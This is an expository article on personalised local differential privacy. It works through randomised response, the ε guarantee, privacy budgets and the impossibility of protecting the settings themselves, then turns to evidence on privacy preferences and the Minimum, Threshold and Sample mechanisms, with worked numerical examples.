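# Personalised Local Differential Privacy: Letting Each Data Contributor Choose a Privacy Parameter

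## Local differential privacy and the parameter ε

Local differential privacy is a method of gathering statistics about a group of people without gathering anyone's true data. Each contributor's device adds random noise to an answer before sending it to the collector, the organisation gathering the statistics. The collector can estimate percentages and averages from thousands of these noisy reports, but can learn only a limited amount from any one of them. The privacy parameter, a number written ε (epsilon), sets that limit. A smaller ε makes the contributor's answer more private and the collector's statistics less accurate. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) lists Google and Apple among the method's users. Google collected browser settings from Chrome this way, and Apple has used it to study emoji and typing on its phones.

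Usually the collector picks one ε for everybody. Personalised local differential privacy lets each contributor pick their own. The oldest version of the method, which needs only a coin, helps explain what they would be picking.

### Two coins and an awkward question

Suppose a survey asks students whether they have ever cheated in an exam. Some of those who have will refuse to answer and others will lie, so the result will come out too low. In 1965 S. L. Warner proposed a remedy, randomised response. In the version that textbooks favour, the student flips a coin where nobody else can see it. On heads, the student answers truthfully. On tails, the student flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. (Warner's own design used a spinner, according to OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys*, which made the odds easy to change.)

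A student who has cheated says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A student who has not cheated says "yes" only if the first coin lands tails and the second heads, which has probability 1/4. On average, three in four reports are therefore true, but a single "yes" does not prove that the student cheated, because the coins may have produced it.

A "yes" is still evidence, though. Students who have cheated are three times as likely to give one as students who have not, and for "no" the same ratio holds the other way round. The parameter ε is the natural logarithm of that ratio:

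ε = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

The logarithm is useful when a person reports more than once, because the ratios multiply and so their logarithms add.

The collector now has a pile of answers of which a quarter are false, and has to correct for that. This step is debiasing. If θ is the true share of cheats, the expected share of "yes" reports is 0.25 + 0.5θ, a formula that *A Statistical Overview on Data Privacy* (2020) gives for a similar question about stealing. Say 340 students out of 1,000 report "yes". Then the estimate is

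(0.34 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.18

or 18%, a little over half of what the raw count suggests. The same sum in heads: about 500 students answered at random, and about 250 of those said "yes". That leaves 90 "yes" answers among the 500 or so who told the truth, and 90 out of 500 is 18%.

The estimate is right on average, but the coins will rarely split exactly evenly. With 1,000 students, this randomness alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 15% or 21%. The estimated share of cheats can even be negative. It would have been minus 2% if only 240 students had said "yes".

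### The guarantee

Coins are one example of a randomiser, the procedure on the contributor's device that turns a true value into a noisy report. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, gave the general theory of such procedures its standard form. A randomiser M satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two values v and v′ that a contributor might hold and any report y that the device might send,

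Pr[M(v) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(v′) = y]

The inequality means that changing the contributor's true value can make any given report at most e^ε times as likely. In the two-coin example, e^ε is 3. At ε = 0, each report is as likely under one true value as under any other, so the collector learns nothing from it.

This is a worst-case bound, so it must hold even for the most revealing report and the most different pair of values. It holds regardless of what the collector already knows or how much computing power it has. As long as the true value stays on the device, nothing the collector does with the report afterwards, including debiasing, can weaken the guarantee.

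For a yes/no question, the device reports the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. The ratio of the two probabilities is e^ε, so setting ε = ln 3 gives the same 3/4 chance of a true answer as the two coins. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues describe a Warner-style survey with a truth probability of 2/3, which corresponds to ε = ln 2, or about 0.7. If a share λ of the reports is "yes", the corrected estimate of the true share is ((e^ε + 1)λ − 1)/(e^ε − 1) (Pan, 2024, *Randomized Response with Gradual Release of Privacy Budget*).

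The table below shows the effects of different settings of ε for 1,000 contributors. Its last column uses the variance formula from *Production of Categorical Data Verifying Differential Privacy* (2022), e^ε/(n(e^ε − 1)²) for n reports, which includes only error from the noise.

| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | Chance that a report is true | Standard deviation of the estimated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
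| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 32 points |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 6.3 points |
| 1.1 (ln 3) | 3 | 75% | 2.7 points |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 0.4 points |

The scale is far from even. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 turns a useless survey into a rough one, while going from 2 to 4 buys the collector less than one percentage point and lets the device tell the truth almost every time. (How much danger each of these settings puts a person in is a separate matter, for a later section.)

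At the same ε, a smaller share of reports is true when a question has more possible answers. Under the corresponding rule in Pan's paper for m possible answers, a person reports the true one with probability e^ε/(e^ε + m − 1) and each of the others with probability 1/(e^ε + m − 1). If there are ten possible answers and ε is still ln 3, only a quarter of the reports are true. For numbers such as ages or incomes, the usual method is to add Laplace noise, a positive or negative random amount whose likelihood falls exponentially with its size. The typical size of the noise is the largest difference that one person's data could make to the answer, divided by ε, so halving ε doubles the noise.

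### Whom to trust, and what it costs

Differential privacy did not begin on people's own devices. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, a paper that first appeared in 2006, defined it for what researchers now call the central model. There the contributors hand their true answers to a trusted collector, who adds noise only to the results it publishes. The inequality looks much the same, but it compares whole datasets. For any two neighbouring datasets D and D′, and any set S of possible results, it requires that

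Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Neighbouring datasets are two datasets that differ in one person's record. Some authors define D′ as D with one person added or removed, while others keep the number of people fixed and change one person's data. Changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism with parameter ε under the first convention may have 2ε under the second. The question hardly comes up in the local model, where each device handles a dataset of one and the neighbours are any two values that its owner might hold. The local guarantee therefore hides the contributor's answer, but the collector may still know who took part.

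Neither model protects people from what a study finds about the population. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer. The study would have reached the same conclusion without this smoker's record, so by the standard of differential privacy it leaked nothing about them.

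The argument for the local model is that contributors don't have to trust the collector with their true answers. A central collector holds everyone's true answers in one place, which Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, call a single point of failure. One breach or one dishonest collector exposes them all. In the local model, a breach of the collector's server exposes only noisy reports. Contributors must still trust the software on their own devices to add the noise properly.

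The central model's advantage is that it is much more accurate. Karmitsa and colleagues imagine a health survey of 1,000 people, 600 of whom have some condition. Under the central model, the agency counts all 600 and publishes a figure such as 598 or 603. Under the local model, it receives about 550 "yes" reports from the two-coin procedure and uses them to estimate that roughly 600 people have the condition. If both models use ε = ln 3, the Laplace noise in the central count has a standard deviation of about 1.3 people, while the noise in the local estimate has a standard deviation of about 27.

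The gap between central and local noise widens in absolute terms as a survey grows. The central noise stays at 1.3 people however many take part, because one person can still change the count by only one. The local noise grows with the square root of the number of contributors, a difference Dwork and colleagues point out. With a million people, it reaches about 870, less than a tenth of a percentage point of the total. This helps to explain why the local model has appealed mainly to companies with very many users.

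When ε is small, local privacy reduces the effective sample size from n to nε² in many problems of estimating a single number, according to *Functional Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2026). A thousand reports at ε = 0.1 are then about as informative as ten unrandomised answers. The loss is greater for some quantities, such as entropy, a measure of how evenly a population spreads over a set of categories. In very large samples, the number of categories no longer affects the error of an entropy estimate made from true data, but it still affects the error of one made from locally private data.

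The theorems in *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds* (2013) imply that Warner's procedure already makes optimal use of its sample, so a different randomiser would not make the yes/no survey more accurate. A collector that wants better statistics from the local model needs more contributors or a larger ε.

### Repeated reports and the privacy budget

So far, we have assumed one report per person. Suppose the student is asked the exam question again next term and flips fresh coins. A student who has cheated says "yes" both times with probability 9/16, and one who has not does so with probability 1/16. The ratio rises from 3 to 9, so ε rises from ln 3 (about 1.1) to ln 9 (about 2.2). The ε values of successive reports about the same data add up, a property called composition. Dwork and colleagues prove it in general, including for a collector who chooses each new question based on the earlier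 answers.

Repeated reports make it easier for the collector to infer a contributor's true answer. One report is right 75% of the time, the majority of three is right 84% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right about 97% of the time. With eleven reports, the total ε is about 12 and the coin flips give almost no protection.

Each contributor therefore has a privacy budget, the total ε they allow across all reports. A student with a budget of 2.2 can answer the two-coin question twice, after which the device must stop. The budget only works if somebody keeps track of the total, which is harder when there are several collectors. Dwork and colleagues consider two hospitals that share some patients and each publish statistics with parameter ε. For a patient of both hospitals, the guarantee is 2ε, even if neither hospital knows about the other.

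A device can limit the total ε of its reports by flipping the coins once, storing the noisy answer and sending the same one whenever the question is repeated, since a copy reveals nothing new. Pan considers a contributor who has already reported and then decides to allow a larger ε. Suppose a student has answered at ln 3 and now accepts a total of ln 9. A fresh two-coin report would use up the difference, but would leave the collector with two answers that are each true only 75% of the time. In Pan's scheme, the device bases the new report on the earlier one. If the earlier report was true, the device repeats it with probability 97.5%; if it was false, the device corrects it with probability 67.5%. The new report is then true 90% of the time, as if the student had chosen ln 9 at the start, and the total ε for the two reports is ln 9.

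### One ε for everybody

So far we have taken ε as given. Dwork and colleagues call it "a parameter chosen by policy". The data collector normally chooses one value, and every device runs the same randomiser. *A Comprehensive Survey on Local Differential Privacy Toward Data Statistics and Analysis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this global constraint with a personalised one, in which each user chooses ε to suit their own preference.

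Letting each contributor choose ε complicates the collector's work, even though the noise is already added on the contributor's own device and only a number in the software has to differ. If one student in the exam survey picks 0.5 and the next picks 2, the first tells the truth 62% of the time and the second 88%, so the 0.25 and 0.5 in the collector's correction are wrong for both. The collector needs a way to combine reports of unequal quality and may need to know each student's ε, which is itself information about the student. The first question to settle, however, is what each student's ε still guarantees when everyone else's is different.

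## What a personal privacy parameter guarantees

A contributor who picks their own ε gets the guarantee that the same ε would give in a survey where everybody used it. Personalised local differential privacy (PLDP) is the ordinary local definition with a subscript added. Contributor u chooses ε_u, and u's device runs a randomiser M_u such that, for any two values v and v′ that u might hold and any report y,

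Pr[M_u(v) = y] ≤ e^(ε_u) · Pr[M_u(v′) = y]

Wang and colleagues write the definition this way. *Sum Estimation under Personalized Local Differential Privacy* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same model, in which each user privatises their data with "a possibly different privacy parameter".

Suppose two students, Anna and Ben, answer the question about cheating in an exam. Anna sets ε to 0.5 and Ben sets it to 2. Both of their devices use the usual randomiser for yes/no questions. In the last two rows of the table, the collector initially believes that each student has a 20% chance of having cheated.

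| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.5 | 2 |
| Chance that the report is true | 62% | 88% |
| Chance that the report is false | 38% | 12% |
| Largest ratio, e^ε | 1.65 | 7.4 |
| Collector's belief after a "yes" | 29% | 65% |
| Collector's belief after a "no" | 13% | 3% |

Each student's privacy parameter limits the factor by which their report can change the collector's odds that they cheated. Anna's report can raise or lower those odds by a factor of at most 1.65, and Ben's by a factor of at most 7.4. The collector's final odds also depend on its odds before the report, which neither student controls.

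The inequality compares Anna's report with the report her own device would have sent if her answer had been different, not with Ben's report. The collector can therefore know that a "yes" from Ben is much better evidence than a "yes" from Anna without violating either person's guarantee. Each ε is also an upper limit, so if the collector ran everyone's device at 0.5, Ben's guarantee would still hold and he would get more privacy than he asked for.

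### What the collector and other contributors can do

Anna's device generates its report using only her answer, her setting and its own coin flips. Ben could choose a very large ε, lie, or give the collector his true answer and a record of his device's coin flips, and Anna's device would still report her true answer 62% of the time.

Processing Anna's report afterwards cannot weaken the guarantee either, and the proof takes one line. Suppose the collector computes some result z from the report and everything else that it holds. Then

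Pr[z | v] = Σ_y Pr[z | y] · Pr[M(v) = y] ≤ e^ε · Σ_y Pr[z | y] · Pr[M(v′) = y] = e^ε · Pr[z | v′]

The first step works because Anna's true answer can affect z only through the report y, a property called post-processing. *Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (Alaggan, Gambs and Kermarrec, 2015) proved a version of it for personal settings in the central model.

Some collectors question people one after another and adapt each question to the earlier reports, a design that Wang and colleagues call interactive. Anna's guarantee still holds in this design, as long as any randomiser the collector asks her device to run satisfies her privacy parameter of 0.5. It is safer for the device to check this itself.

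As with the smoker in the medical study, Anna's ε does not hide what the survey finds about people like her. If the survey finds that 90% of her class cheated, a "no" from her device lowers the collector's belief that she cheated only from 90% to about 85%. Her ε also does not stop Ben from telling the collector that the two of them cheated together.

### Choosing a safe region

An earlier definition under the same name gives each person two things to choose. Chen, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Private spatial data aggregation in the local setting*, wanted to count how many people are in each part of a map. In their version a person picks an ε and also a "safe region" τ, an area that they do not mind revealing. Someone might be happy for the collector to know which district they are in, but not which street. Bebensee (2019), in *Local Differential Privacy*, a tutorial, gives the requirement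 as follows: for any two locations l and l′ inside τ, and any set O of possible reports,

Pr[M(l) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(l′) ∈ O]

If τ is the whole map, this guarantee is PLDP as Wang and colleagues define it. It gives no protection if τ is a single point, because the inequality then compares a location only with itself.

The reason for having a region is accuracy. Take a map of 1,000 squares and a person with ε = 2. If the device has to hide all the squares among one another, the simple rule for many possible answers lets it report the true square only 0.7% of the time. If the person's safe region has ten squares, and the device hides only those ten among one another, the figure rises to 45%. (Chen and colleagues use a more elaborate protocol, but it exploits the same saving.)

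The inequality does not limit how easily the collector can tell two locations apart unless both are inside τ. A report may therefore prove that the person is in the region. Chen and colleagues' server groups people by safe region, so it needs each person's region anyway. Jung and Park (2020), who adapted the idea for location-based services and added incentives for accurate data, likewise perturb a location only within the region that the user is willing to disclose.

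As a result, protection drops abruptly at the region's border. Two houses on either side of it may be very easy to tell apart, even though two houses at opposite ends of the region are hard to distinguish. Wang and colleagues describe an alternative, local d-privacy, in which the permitted ratio is e^(ε·d) for two values at distance d, so protection weakens gradually with distance instead of dropping at a border.

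A safe region also has to contain the person. If Anna picks her home district and then travels to another city, the definition doesn't limit what her device may reveal there. Drawing a small circle around her current location doesn't help either, because her device could add noise inside the circle exactly as the definition requires and the collector could still find her at its centre.

Wang and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues for PLDP but leave out the region, and Sun and colleagues also omit it in their summary of the model. The omission matters little for a yes/no question, because a region would be useful only if it contained both answers.

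### When a trusted collector holds the data

The central model has its own version of personal settings. Jorgensen, Yu and Cormode (2015), in *Conservative or Liberal?*, called it personalised differential privacy. It starts from a privacy specification, a list that gives an ε to every person in some universe of users, such as all the patients of a hospital. The list covers people who are not in the dataset, and anyone who makes no choice gets a default, for which the paper suggests 1. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in whether they contain user u's record, then for any set S of possible results

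Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε_u) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

This resembles the local version but is harder to satisfy, because a central collector publishes one result that has to meet every contributor's inequality at once. In the local version, Ben's device and Anna's device can each add their own noise. If both records go into the same total, the collector can't add a lot of noise for Anna and a little for Ben, so it has to limit how much Anna's record can change the total, for example by giving it less weight.

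Jorgensen and colleagues assume that the specification is public, just as ε is public in ordinary differential privacy. A person's setting therefore "must not indicate anything about their sensitive values". They think this requirement is reasonable because the setting belongs to the person, not to any particular piece of data. A politician's job may lead her to want more privacy for her browsing history than most people do, even if the history itself is ordinary. Users might also choose a setting when they register for a service, before they have produced any data. Jorgensen and colleagues warn that the guarantee may fail if the requirement is not met.

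Alaggan and colleagues independently developed a finer-grained version called heterogeneous differential privacy. Each person has a profile of items, such as bookmarked web pages, and gives each item a weight between 0 and 1. The mechanism then protects item i with parameter ε·v_i, where v_i is the item's weight. If the overall ε is 2, an item with weight 0.25 has a parameter of 0.5, and an item with weight 0 cannot affect the result.

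This guarantee covers one item at a time. The parameter for a whole profile is the sum of the parameters of all its items. In one of the paper's datasets, from the bookmarking site Delicious, the average profile had 135 web addresses, so a parameter of 0.1 for each address gives a total of 13.5. Alaggan and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They write that if a profile contains only pages about cancer, the system has to leak that topic to be of any use.

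Whether the unit is a person or an item, a mechanism that gives everybody the strictest setting satisfies the personalised guarantee, and any mechanism that satisfies the guarantee gives everybody at least the protection of the loosest setting. The second claim needs the inequality to hold in both directions, as the PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* points out. A collector that wants to advertise a single ε for a survey of Anna and Ben therefore has to advertise Ben's 2, even though Anna was promised 0.5.

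### Hiding that someone took part

Jorgensen and colleagues compare a dataset that contains Anna's record with one that does not. Alaggan and colleagues compare two datasets that both contain the item but with different values. In *Tight Bounds for Gaussian Mean Estimation under Personalized Differential Privacy*, Dong and Ge (2026) call the add-or-remove version unbounded, because the number of records can vary, and the replacement version bounded, because the number is fixed.

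Only the unbounded definition protects participation. Suppose a clinic surveys its HIV patients and publishes the exact number who took part. Under the bounded definition, neighbouring datasets always have the same size, so the exact headcount satisfies the definition with ε = 0 for every patient. But someone who knows all the other participants can subtract them from the headcount and learn whether Anna took part. The unbounded definition compares the dataset with Anna to the dataset without her. Their headcounts differ, so publishing the exact number violates the inequality for any finite ε, and the clinic has to add noise.

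When people choose their own ε, a published list of the participants' settings can reveal who took part. If Anna is the only patient of the clinic with an ε of 0.01, a list that includes 0.01 shows that she took part. In the bounded version, the collector may publish this list. In the unbounded version, the public knows which ε each possible user would have, but the collector must keep the list of settings in the actual dataset secret because it depends on who is in the dataset.

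Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an unbounded guarantee of 0.5 gives Anna a bounded guarantee of 1. A bounded guarantee does not imply an unbounded one, because replacements never change the number of records.

The stronger protection makes the collector's work harder. Estimators for the bounded case typically compute each record's weight from the public list of settings, which doesn't exist in the unbounded case. Dong and Ge can still estimate the mean of a normal distribution in the unbounded case with the same error as in the bounded case, up to logarithmic factors. However, their method needs a larger minimum sample, which grows as 1/ε^1.5 instead of 1/ε, where ε is the strictest setting in the data. If ε is 0.01, the minimum sample rises from on the order of 100 people to on the order of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

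PLDP corresponds to the bounded version, since the collector may know whose device sent each report. A local survey could hide who took part by treating "did not take part" as a possible answer, but non-participants' devices would then have to send reports too.

### Adding up personal settings

Jorgensen and colleagues proved that ε values add up separately for each person across studies. Suppose Anna takes part in two studies, each at ε = 0.5. Ben takes part only in the first, at ε = 2, and a third student, Clara, only in the second, at ε = 1. The totals are then 1 for Anna, 2 for Ben and 1 for Clara. A collector that kept only one ε per study would have to use the largest in each, 2 and 1, and could guarantee everyone only a total of 3.

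In the local model too, a strict setting for each report does not guarantee a strict overall limit. If Anna and Ben each have a privacy budget of 2, Ben's device can answer one question at his setting and Anna's can answer four at hers. Once Anna's device has answered the same question four times, the bound on what the collector can learn about her is as loose as the bound for Ben.

The definition of PLDP sets no limit on the number of reports, so it is normally up to the software on the device to enforce the budget. Bebensee recounts a case where the total was much larger than the figure for a single report. Tang and colleagues examined Apple's software and found that it guaranteed an ε of 1 or 2 for each transmission, but allowed enough transmissions for the total to reach 16 in a day. If people could choose their own ε on such a system, they would need to know whether they were choosing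 the 1 or the 16. (Data that devices send continuously, such as hourly readings, raise the further problem of how to spread a budget over time.)

### Why the settings have to stay fixed

All of these definitions take the settings as given and describe what happens when the data change. *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (Cyffers and Ziani, 2026) shows that extending the definition to protect the settings as well does not work.

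Suppose each record is a pair (x, ε) of a person's data and their privacy setting, and two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one such pair, in any way. Suppose also that when a record changes from (x, ε) to (x′, ε′), the probability of any set of results must change by a factor of at most e^min(ε, ε′), so that the stricter setting applies. Every mechanism that meets this seemingly natural requirement is 2ε*-differentially private for everyone, where ε* is the strictest setting that anybody has.

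The proof goes through an intermediate dataset. Let D and D′ be two neighbours that differ in Ben's record, and let D″ be the same dataset with Ben's record replaced by one whose setting is ε*. D and D″ are neighbours, and the stricter of the two settings is ε*, so

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε*) · Pr[M(D″) ∈ S]

D″ and D′ are neighbours too, and by the same reasoning

Pr[M(D″) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε*) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

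Substituting the second inequality into the first gives a factor of e^(2ε*), whatever Ben's own setting was. Specialists had known this result for years, but there was no public source for it, so Cyffers and Ziani wrote out the proof, crediting the result to Kobbi Nissim, Salil Vadhan and David Xiao.

The argument doesn't depend on any special property of means or counts, so it applies to every mechanism, and to a single device as well as a whole dataset. It requires only that someone could choose ε*, not that anyone has. If the menu offers 0.5 and 2, Ben's device has to behave as if he had chosen 1 or less, and can report the true answer at most 73% of the time instead of 88%. If the menu goes down to 0.01, the limit for everybody is 50.5%, which is practically a coin flip, so there would be no point in letting people choose.

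The devices in the table above do not meet the more ambitious definition. A student who has cheated sends a false "no" 12% of the time at Ben's setting and 38% of the time at Anna's. The second rate is 3.2 times the first, but Anna's stricter setting allows a ratio of at most 1.65.

Cyffers and Ziani, like most of the literature, therefore use a definition that fixes the list of settings and lets only the data vary. The add-or-remove version avoids the collapse differently, because Ben's own setting of 2 limits the effect of removing his record, however strict the other settings are. *Mean Estimation Under Heterogeneous Privacy Demands* (2023) explains that fixing the settings means a person's ε does not depend on their data and is not itself private.

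PLDP likewise guarantees Anna that, given her setting of 0.5, a different answer would have changed the probability of any report by a factor of at most 1.65. The guarantee does not cover the 0.5 itself, which her device may send to the collector openly, even if students who have cheated tend to choose smaller values. Chaudhuri and Courtade study this kind of case in *Private Estimation When Data and Privacy Demands Are Correlated*.

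The privacy setting can itself have some protection, though a looser one. Alaggan and colleagues keep each weight secret from everyone but its owner, and prove that their mechanism protects a change in one weight with the full, unweighted ε as long as the profile stays the same. For example, with an overall ε of 2 and an item of weight 0.25, the bound is 0.5 if only the item changes and 2 if only the weight changes. If both change, the two theorems together give a bound of 2.5, five times the one the owner chose.

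## The case for letting each contributor choose

A definition that gives Anna an ε of 0.5 and Ben an ε of 2 is worthwhile only if people want different amounts of privacy and someone benefits from treating them differently. Jorgensen and colleagues argue that both are true. They also argue that people should have a say in how much privacy they get, and expect that giving them one will make them more willing to contribute data and the resulting statistics more accurate.

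### Privacy on one's own terms

The evidence that people differ in their concern about privacy comes mostly from surveys. Jorgensen and colleagues cite a large study of online shopping by Berendt and colleagues, which found a clear group of "privacy fundamentalists" and another group with only marginal concern. The rest fell in between and worried about different things. Other researchers have found similar clusters, and have linked attitudes to privacy with age, income, politics and culture. For their experiments, Jorgensen and colleagues took proportions from a survey by Acquisti and Grossklags, in which 54% of people had high concern, 37% medium and 9% low.

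If those figures are even roughly right, no single ε will suit everybody. Jorgensen and colleagues also quote Alan Westin's definition of privacy as the individual's ability "to control the terms under which personal information is acquired and used". A collector that sets one ε for everyone lets people decide whether to contribute, but not on what terms. This argument holds whether or not the choice improves the statistics. Someone who cares about setting her own terms has a reason to want the choice even if she picks the same ε the collector would have.

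More recent evidence complicates the picture of fixed types. *Taste for Privacy* (2026) draws on 2,912 survey responses from 782 college students in the northeastern United States, collected in 2023 and 2024. Their comfort with sharing personal information varied from student to student, but it also depended on the context and on who would receive the data. People of colour, for example, were less comfortable sharing with the police, employers and financial institutions. (These attitudes were not just talk. Each step up in discomfort with social media platforms raised the odds of stricter privacy settings by 37%.)

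This supports the claim that privacy preferences differ, but it also counts against having each contributor choose one ε when registering for a service and keep it for all later data. A student might accept ε = 2 for a survey about canteen food but want ε = 0.1 for one about drugs. The local model could handle this fairly easily, since a device can store a different ε for each collector or topic.

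### Whether choice brings in more data

Jorgensen and colleagues write that people who have control over their privacy are more inclined to contribute data, and to do so truthfully. For this they cite only Stewart and Segars (2002), *An Empirical Examination of the Concern for Information Privacy Instrument*. According to its abstract, that study analysed 355 consumers' answers to a questionnaire about privacy concerns, to see whether its parts measure separate concerns or one overall concern. The abstract reports no comparison between people with more control and people with less.

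*Misplaced Confidences*, by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, provides better evidence from three experiments. In one of them, 134 students answered ten yes/no questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. The researchers told one group that answering a question gave permission to publish the answer. Other groups had to tick a box before the researchers could publish anything, either once for the whole survey or separately for each question. Students in every group could prevent publication of an answer by skipping the question, so the boxes mainly made their control more visible. The share of answers that students released was about 25 percentage points higher with a single box than with none, and 36 points higher with a box for each question. One group could also choose whether to publish their gender, age and country of birth. Every student in that group agreed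 to publish all three, which would make them much easier to identify.

In the other two experiments, the researchers took control away from the participants. In one, they invited 132 students to fill in a profile for a campus networking site. They told half that the site would publish every profile, and the other half that it would publish a random 50% of them. The second group's profiles were half as likely to be published, yet these students answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. In a similar experiment with 200 students, opening the site to faculty made students more cautious, but much less so if they were certain that their profile would appear.

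There is decent evidence that a feeling of control makes people disclose more, but the feeling seems to matter more than the actual risk. Brandimarte and colleagues conclude that finer privacy controls can leave people more exposed, much as drivers with seat belts may drive more recklessly. That should concern anyone who supports personal settings for the contributors' sake, though it might not bother a collector that only wants more data. The networking experiment raises another problem for local privacy in particular, because a random element made the students safer and they still held back. However, none of the experiments involved noisy answers. The researchers also counted answers without checking them, so the results don't show that control makes people more truthful.

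Studies disagree about whether promising differential privacy makes people more willing to share data. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, surveyed 2,424 people, who imagined sharing their salary with a pay-transparency initiative or their medical records with a research charity. Respondents were more willing to share when they thought leaks were less likely, but telling them that the system used differential privacy made no difference, whichever of six descriptions they saw. Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, found that promising differential privacy did make people more willing to share, especially when the information was sensitive. Cummings and colleagues think the results differ because Xiong and colleagues tested whether participants understood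 the description and excluded those who failed twice. Neither team studied a choice between levels of protection.

Another reply, from theory, is that people can choose whether to take part without also choosing ε. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) models people who decide whether to join a data-sharing group and how much noise to add to their own data. Only members can use the resulting estimate. Each member bears all of their own privacy loss but shares the harm from an inaccurate estimate with the other members, so members add too much noise. In this model, if a central designer sets one ε and people remain free to stay out, both overall welfare and accuracy come within a constant factor of the best that a planner in full control could achieve. The paper states that "the main source of inefficiency is letting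 players choose their own" ε.

This is a serious objection to the participation argument but a weaker one to the argument from control. The model treats privacy as a cost and assigns no value to having the choice. It also leaves out Brandimarte and colleagues' finding that having a choice makes people more willing to share.

### Minimum, Threshold and Sample

The accuracy argument starts with a trusted collector who holds the true data of many people, half like Anna and half like Ben, and must use the same ε for all of them. If ε is 0.5, people like Ben get more protection than they asked for, and the statistics are noisier than they need to be. If ε is 2, the collector must either break its promise to people like Anna or leave their data out. Jorgensen and colleagues developed methods called Minimum and Threshold from these two options, then proposed a third, Sample, intended to improve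 on both.

The Minimum approach runs an ordinary differentially private method on everyone's data, using the strictest ε anyone has chosen. One very cautious person can therefore make the result useless, even if a million others chose weaker privacy.

Threshold sets a cut-off t. The collector drops everyone whose ε is below t and runs an ordinary method with parameter t on the rest. The people dropped are protected because their records can't affect the result, and the others are protected because they chose an ε of t or higher.

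Sample also keeps everyone whose ε is at least t, but it gives the others a chance of getting in. The collector includes the record of a contributor u with ε_u below t with probability

π_u = (e^(ε_u) − 1) / (e^t − 1)

and then runs an ordinary t-private method on the records it has drawn. If t is 2, Ben's record always gets in and Anna's gets in about 10% of the time. An observer can't be sure that the collector used Anna's record at all, and this doubt makes up the difference between the protection of the ordinary method and the protection that she chose.

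To see that the probability is the right one, let q be the probability of some set of results when Anna's record is not in the dataset. Now add her record. With probability 1 − π the collector doesn't draw it, and the probability of those results is still q. With probability π the collector does draw it, and the ordinary method then guarantees that the probability is at most e^t·q. Altogether, the probability is at most

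(1 − π)·q + π·e^t·q = (1 + π(e^t − 1))·q = e^(ε_u)·q

where the last step just substitutes the formula for π. The inequality in the other direction also holds, because ε_u is smaller than t. For someone like Ben, whose ε is at least t, π is 1 and the bound is e^t, which is no more than he allowed. Since the collector draws each record independently, nobody else's setting enters into the calculation.

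The proof requires only t-privacy of the ordinary method, so Sample works with any t-private method, from a simple count to a regression. Later researchers have used the same idea to train machine-learning models. If t equals the strictest setting, Sample is the same as Minimum.

### Choosing the cut-off

A high t means little noise but few records from cautious people, and a low t means the opposite. Jorgensen and colleagues give an example in which 200 people answer a yes/no question and 20 of them answer "yes". Cautious people, who make up 65% of the group, have chosen an ε of 0.1, and the rest have chosen 1. The collector wants to count the "yes" answers. If both groups are equally likely to answer "yes", 13 of the 20 come from cautious people.

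With t = 1, Sample includes each cautious person with probability 0.061, so it misses about 12 of the 13. The squared error from missing records is about 150, and the Laplace noise adds 2. Lowering t to 0.2 raises the probability to 0.475. The error from missing records then falls to about 50 while the error from noise rises to 50, so the total drops from about 152 to about 100. The table also includes Minimum and Threshold, calculated in the same way.

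| Method | Squared error from missing records | Squared error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (everyone at 0.1) | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Threshold, t = 1 | 169 | 2 | 171 |
| Sample, t = 1 | 150 | 2 | 152 |
| Sample, t = 0.2 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Even the best of these is not very good. A squared error of 100 means the count is typically off by 10, when the right answer is 20.

Most of the error in the lower three rows comes from failing to correct for the missing people. Jorgensen and colleagues assume that a person's setting is unrelated to their data. If that is true, and the collector may use the sizes of the two groups, it can count the "yes" answers among the 70 less cautious people, add noise at ε = 1 and multiply by 200/70. The squared error of this corrected Threshold method is about 50, half that of the best version of Sample in the table. The same correction lowers the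 error of Sample with t = 1 to about 42, which leaves Sample slightly ahead.

The best t depends on the data, and a collector that tunes t on private records may leak information about them. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest tuning it on old data that is no longer sensitive, or using part of the cautious users' privacy budget to tune it. Otherwise, they recommend setting t to either the largest ε in the dataset or the average ε.

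### Counts, medians and incomes

The 2015 experiments compared these methods on three tasks. By default, Jorgensen and colleagues put 54% of people in a cautious group, with privacy settings drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.2. Another 37% had settings between 0.2 and 1, and the remaining 9% all had a setting of 1. Minimum therefore used a setting of 0.01. Threshold kept only the data from people with a setting of 1 and discarded the other 91%. Jorgensen and colleagues did not try to find a better cut-off.

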